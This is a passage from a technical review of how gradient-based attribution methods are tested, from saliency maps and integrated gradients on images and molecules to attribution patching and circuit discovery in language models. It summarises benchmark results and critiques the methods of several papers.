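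Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make this problem worse. Motif 12 consists of a carbon with one hydrogen, the oxygen double-bonded to that carbon, and one other neighbour of the carbon. The original network detects it in a single layer, and IG was perfect on all 9,999 molecules. The new network has six layers, four of which just pass the information on, provided that each atom has a neighbour that is itself bonded to something. Every bonded atom meets this condition, so these four layers never change the answer for a real molecule.

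On fractional molecules, however, the condition lets neighbouring atoms affect the output. With the new network, IG was perfect for only 7.6% of molecules, although its mean AUROC was still 0.97. The two networks compute different functions away from real molecules, so this doesn't break implementation invariance. IG had the same weakness in the earlier example of times on a circle.

A third design reversed the ranking of the methods. It uses a more standard type of layer and detects molecules that contain both a bonded fluorine and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. The saliency map had a mean AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.708 for IG. The saliency map was perfect for three of the 9,999 molecules, and IG for none. One reason is that this network represents both oxygen and a missing atom as a list of zeros. Changing the input from the baseline to an oxygen therefore has no effect, so IG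 gives the oxygen no credit. The saliency map does credit it, but apparently by accident, because it uses the slopes for other elements that the atom could have been.

These results are strong evidence that each kind of error can happen, but they don't show how often it happens in trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the test to rank methods.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

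Even when nobody knows the right explanation, we may know when it should change. Replacing a network's weights with random values erases everything it has learned, so a map that depends on what it learned should look different afterwards. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. The first randomises the weights layer by layer, from the output downwards, and compares the map with the original at each stage. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

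The plain gradient changed in both tests, and SmoothGrad changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized.

The result for IG depended on whether the scores kept their signs. IG's map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map also persisted when they used absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

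The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ explains this. Suppose the baseline is black, one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the network's slopes are random. The brighter pixel's score will typically be nine times as large, but its sign will be random. A map of the scores' sizes therefore resembles the image whatever the network has learned. This isn't an error in IG, since bright pixels do contribute more to the difference between an untrained network's outputs for the image and for black. But a map of absolute values can look convincing even for an untrained network, which is a good reason to keep the signs.

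A method can also fail the test and still be faithful. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with another altered version of MNIST, designed to produce such a failure. Every picture has noise scattered over it, and the brightness of the noise encodes the digit. EG maps looked the same for a trained network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained one. On ordinary photographs, such a match would be much more suspicious, but nobody knows in advance how different the two maps should be.

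Passing the test proves even less. A method that used the weights only to generate random numbers would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed, but it would explain nothing. The test can show that a method ignores the network, as it did with guided backpropagation, but not that the other methods are right.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a similar test that included GradientSHAP, the common software version of EG. They replaced the weights in ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two maps:

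| Network | Saliency map | IG | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

GradientSHAP's maps changed more than those of integrated gradients on all eight networks in the test. Some of this difference may be sampling noise. GradientSHAP draws baselines at random, so two maps from the same unchanged network would also differ. Comparing two such maps would show how much of the change comes from the weights.

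### Overlap with the object

Many studies treat the object in the picture as the right answer and measure how well the map overlaps with it. Cedro and Chlebus did this for 11 image networks on three datasets in which people had outlined the relevant area, mainly to test whether larger networks give better maps. Larger networks mostly did not, and the largest in a family did significantly better in only 11 of 90 comparisons.

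One of their measures takes the top-scoring pixels, as many as the outlined area contains, and calculates the share that falls inside the area. A random ranking would score about the area's share of the picture, which the table includes for comparison. The other columns give the range over the 11 networks.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Saliency map | IG | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.33–0.36 |
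| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.18 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.016–0.031 |

Comparing raw scores between datasets is misleading because the random level depends on the size of the outlined area. The outlined area for collapsed lungs is so small that the best scores, though very low, are more than twice the random level. The best score for pets is only about 1.2 times the random level.

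Even after this correction, the scores don't measure faithfulness. On the collapsed-lung X-rays, most networks separated patients with and without the condition fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.87. Either the maps don't show what the networks use, or the networks use something outside the outlined area. Cedro and Chlebus consider the second explanation possible, but the overlap score can't establish which is correct. They also acknowledge that overlap is only a proxy, since useful medical evidence can lie outside the outline.

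In Decoy MNIST, a map that correctly highlighted the corner patch would barely overlap the digit, while an edge detector would score well without any information about the network. Overlap with the object therefore measures faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the network uses the object and nothing else.

### Methods that the tests leave out

| Test | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | IG | EG | Average gradient |
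|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST and the version with noise | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| BlockMNIST | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Molecule networks set by hand | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random weights and shuffled labels, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random weights, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as GradientSHAP | No |
| Overlap with outlined areas, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as GradientSHAP | No |

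None of these tests includes the average gradient over a dataset, but its results on some of them are easy to work out. For the molecule networks with the capped readout, the gradient is zero on every molecule, so any average of it is also zero. In the ten-input version of BlockMNIST, the average gradient of the sum model is 1 for the five inputs that can contain the signal and 0 for the other five, which correctly identifies the inputs that matter across the dataset. Interventions on internal units are another way to check the average gradient.

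Decoy MNIST would be a more informative test, because the patch is always in the same place. A brighter corner is always evidence for a 9, so the average gradient of the score for 9 should reveal the patch unless the score is saturated. For the digit 4, a brighter corner raises the score when the patch is darker than the shade for 4 and lowers it when the patch is lighter. Averaged over all ten digits, these slopes could largely cancel, and the average gradient could miss the feature the network relies on most. The mean squared slope would probably still reveal it.

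## How well do averaged gradients predict interventions inside language models?

Researchers can intervene on a network's internal activations as well as its inputs. In a language model, they can overwrite one component's activation, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. They can then compare gradient scores with these changes, without deciding in advance which components should matter.

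### Activation patching

The standard intervention, activation patching, uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In a common test called indirect object identification, the clean prompt might be "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The corrupted prompt changes the second "Paul" to "Lucy", so the prompt no longer favors "Anna" over "Paul". Researchers measure the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Paul".

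The researcher records a component's activation on the corrupted prompt, z′, and inserts it into a run on the clean prompt, where the activation would normally be z:

effect = f(clean run with z′ in place of z) − f(clean run)

If the difference between the scores falls from 3 to 1, the effect is −2.

Researchers check gradient methods against patching because patching measures the effect of a change instead of estimating it. Patching also sets a component to a value it has on an actual prompt, whereas setting it to zero may give it a value it would never take. But the result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, and later components may compensate for the change, which makes its effect look smaller.

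The main drawback of activation patching is the amount of computation it takes, since each component needs its own run for each pair of prompts. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a large language model that has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For a small change in one activation, the output changes by roughly the slope times the size of the change:

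effect ≈ (z′ − z) × ∂f/∂z, with the slope taken on the clean prompt

This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor series. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Researchers then average the estimates over many pairs of prompts.

Distributional influence also averages slopes at activations that real data produce, but it leaves out the difference:

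| Method | Score of unit j |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Average of (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) × ∂f/∂zⱼ |
| Distributional influence | Average of ∂f/∂zⱼ |

Suppose one unit has a slope of 5 but the same activation on both prompts, while another has a slope of 1 and an activation that differs by 3. Patching them changes the output by 0 and 3 respectively, as attribution patching predicts, but influence ranks the first unit higher. Adding 1 to each activation instead, a simple form of steering, raises the output by 5 and 1, as influence predicts.

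### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching uses a single slope, so it misses effects because of saturation, as saliency maps do. It can also overestimate effects. In the running example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), patching x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but attribution patching estimates an increase of 2.

Kramár and colleagues found saturation in attention, the mechanism that determines how much information a language model takes from each earlier token. Attention multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector for each token and converts the products into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its product. If the weight is 0.9997 and patching the key lowers the product by 10, the weight falls to about 0.12, but the slope at the original weight predicts a fall of only 0.003.

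They fix this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

Effects can also cancel within one pair of prompts. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small. GradDrop reduces this problem by blocking the gradient through each layer in turn and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer. In one test, GradDrop corrected three badly underestimated neurons. Two fit the cancellation explanation, with direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third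 did not fit, because it had no direct effect.

AtP* combines both fixes. In tests on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any method that didn't use gradients, and the fixes usually improved it. GradDrop was less useful over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair often has a clear effect on another. For averages over prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend only the attention fix for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

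These results are about finding and ranking components. Kramár and colleagues don't test whether the estimated effects are the right size. They recommend patching the top-ranked components to remove false positives, and they patch random groups of the remaining components to look for any that the estimates missed.

### Averaging along a path

Researchers often want to identify a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the slope with respect to the receiving component's input.

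Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce saturation by averaging that slope along a straight line between the two prompts' word embeddings. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connection from u to v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ at the k-th blend of the two prompts

Here L is the quantity of interest with its sign reversed. The number of steps, m, is only 5, far fewer than integrated gradients (IG) usually needs.

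EAP-IG isn't quite IG for the connection, because the path is straight for the embeddings but not for the activations inside the network. Suppose a unit's activation is z = x² and the output is ReLU(z − 0.5). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5. The output's slope with respect to z is 1 when z exceeds 0.5, which requires x above 0.71, and 0 when z is below 0.5. The slope therefore averages about 0.29 over evenly spaced values of x, but 0.5 over evenly spaced values of z, which is the exact effect.

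Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, integrate gradients along a straight line between activations. They build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which describe each layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When only one activation moves, the integral exactly equals the effect of patching that activation. To save computation, the method moves a group of activations together, so only the group's total is exact. It still needs a separate path for each layer, so the computation grows with the network's depth.

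Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 32,491 connections. They replaced everything outside a circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the original behaviour remained, where 1 means all of it. On a task of naming the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP undervalued the essential connection from the word embeddings to the first layer. But on indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

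EAP-IG's scores correlated with the patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG was better mainly on the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

Path averaging also works with KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. On the clean prompt, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every connection a score of 0. Path averaging avoids this problem because it includes gradients from the blended prompts, which are nonzero.

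### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks, scoring circuits of many sizes with two metrics. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is best. The performance ratio measures how strongly the circuit favours the correct answer relative to the full model, and higher is better.

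The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model in the benchmark, and the averages over all 11 combinations of model and task. The performance ratios come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). "IG, inputs" is the method of Hanna and colleagues, and "IG, activations" is the method of Marks and colleagues.

| Task | Distance: EAP | Distance: IG, inputs | Distance: IG, activations | Ratio: EAP | Ratio: IG, inputs | Ratio: IG, activations |
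|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

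Averaging along the input path gave a higher performance ratio than EAP in all 11 cases. But a ratio well above 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out components that work against that answer. Distance is a better measure of faithfulness, and by that measure averaging along the path made little difference. It was better than EAP in four cases, equal in four and worse in three. The clearest improvement was for Qwen-2.5 on indirect objects, where the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

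The choice of replacement activations mattered more. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, EAP had a distance of 0.03 with activations from the corrupted prompt, but 0.29 with average activations. The benchmark itself uses corrupted prompts, so this resembles the advantage a method has in deletion tests when its baseline matches the one used by the test.

Actually patching each connection didn't always score best either. Its distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 on indirect objects but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it, which may partly explain the failure. But patching connections one at a time also doesn't measure the effect of changing many together, as happens when testing a circuit. A gradient score could therefore predict single patches perfectly and still choose a poor circuit.

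In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, the best performance ratios came from averaging the scores of EAP, both IG versions and a method that learns which connections to remove. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, averaging raised the ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 with the input-path version of IG alone.

More elaborate paths don't necessarily help. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares EAP-IG with EAP-GP, which uses a path that adapts to the gradients. On the indirect-object task, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP in an ordinary model. In an adversarially trained model, it was 0.60 for EAP-IG and −0.70 for EAP-GP.

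### Gradients without the activation difference

None of these comparisons includes the plain average gradient. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Beyond Patching*, which ranks GPT-2 Small's attention heads by gradients averaged over paraphrases of each prompt, with no corrupted prompt. Ranking heads by the size of these gradients was close to random, and ranking them by how consistently the gradients pointed in the same direction was often no better. EAP and EAP-IG did better on all six tasks in the paper's main comparison.

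This is only indirect evidence against distributional influence, because Zhang and colleagues took gradients with respect to the model's weights. A weight's gradient is the gradient for the unit it feeds multiplied by the activation it receives, so it combines influence with activity. The test also replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, which favours scores that include the difference between the original and replacement activations.

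The same gradients were much more useful when Zhang and colleagues looked for directions that many prompts share. Their method finds the main directions of the gradients in each layer, which are the eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product for the weights. It then scores each head by how much it contributes to those directions. These rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG.

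### Features of a sparse autoencoder

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares several scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. It uses two probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from the features whether a film review is positive. One is linear and the other has 32 hidden ReLU units.

For the linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients (IG) and the gradient times the difference from the baseline (gradient × difference) all give feature j the same attribution, wⱼ × (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ is its value and x̄ⱼ is its average over a background sample. For the nonlinear probe, the slope changes along the path from the baseline to the input, so the methods give different attributions. The rank correlation was 0.80 between IG and gradient × difference, 0.62 between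 IG and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × difference.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between these changes and the average scores over 2,000 reviews. "Size" ignores signs and "direction" keeps them.

| Score | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | Nonlinear probe, size | Nonlinear probe, direction |
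|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| IG | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × difference | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | No sign |

The linear probe's weights, which are also its distributional influence, predicted the direction of the effect best. This makes sense for an intervention that adds a fixed amount to a feature.

Xie and Al-Moubayed don't explain why the attributions failed to predict direction, but sampling error can account for it. For the linear probe, the average attribution is wⱼ times the difference between the feature's average over the 2,000 reviews and its average over the 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is only sampling error and its sign is close to random. Expected gradients average to zero over a dataset for the same reason. The attributions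 still tend to be larger for features with large weights and variable activations, which may be why their size had some correlation with the effects.

Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem. With the linear probe, among the features active in a review, the correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the review's own scores and −0.31 for the average scores. With the nonlinear probe, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.44. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. Their conclusion is true of signed attributions with a baseline from the same data, but the average gradient kept information about direction.

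The scores may still be faithful despite the low correlations. They explain the probes' outputs, while the intervention experiments measure changes in GPT-2's own output, and a probe may use features that GPT-2 doesn't. A fairer test would measure changes in the probe's output instead, or compute the gradients of GPT-2's output.

### Signed, absolute or squared averages

The choice of average determines which components look important. The table compares three components over 100 prompts:

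| Effect of patching | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 on half the prompts, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The signed mean is the right choice for predicting how patching a component would change average performance. Averaging absolute values is suited to finding components that matter on individual prompts, and averaging squares gives more weight to rare, large effects.

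Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the size of its average effect, but they estimate it by averaging the absolute values of the estimated effects on each prompt. They found that effects often cancel across prompts, and worried that estimation errors could then hide important components. Averaging absolute values produces more false positives, however. Suppose a component has no effect, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over 100 prompts, the signed mean would typically be within about 0.1 of zero, but the mean absolute value would be about 0.8.

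Some cancellation comes from the choice of the quantity of interest. If it is always the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Paul", a component that copies the correct name has positive effects on some prompts and negative effects on others. If it is the correct name's score minus the wrong name's, the effects have the same sign and a signed mean works.

After averaging, researchers still have to choose whether to rank connections by signed score or by absolute value. Hanna and colleagues use absolute value so that their circuits include components that work against the correct answer. Signed scores would give circuits that perform better but describe the model less completely. Ranking by absolute value may also explain some negative results for small circuits in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, since a few harmful connections can dominate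 a small circuit.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) proposes keeping only connections whose average score has a reliable sign. It resamples the prompts many times, recomputes each connection's average, and builds a confidence interval from these averages. But its formula for the interval divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of resamples, even though that standard deviation is already the standard error. With 100 resamples, the interval is therefore ten times too narrow. Adding more resamples narrows it further, so the method keeps more unreliable connections. Leaving out the division would fix this.
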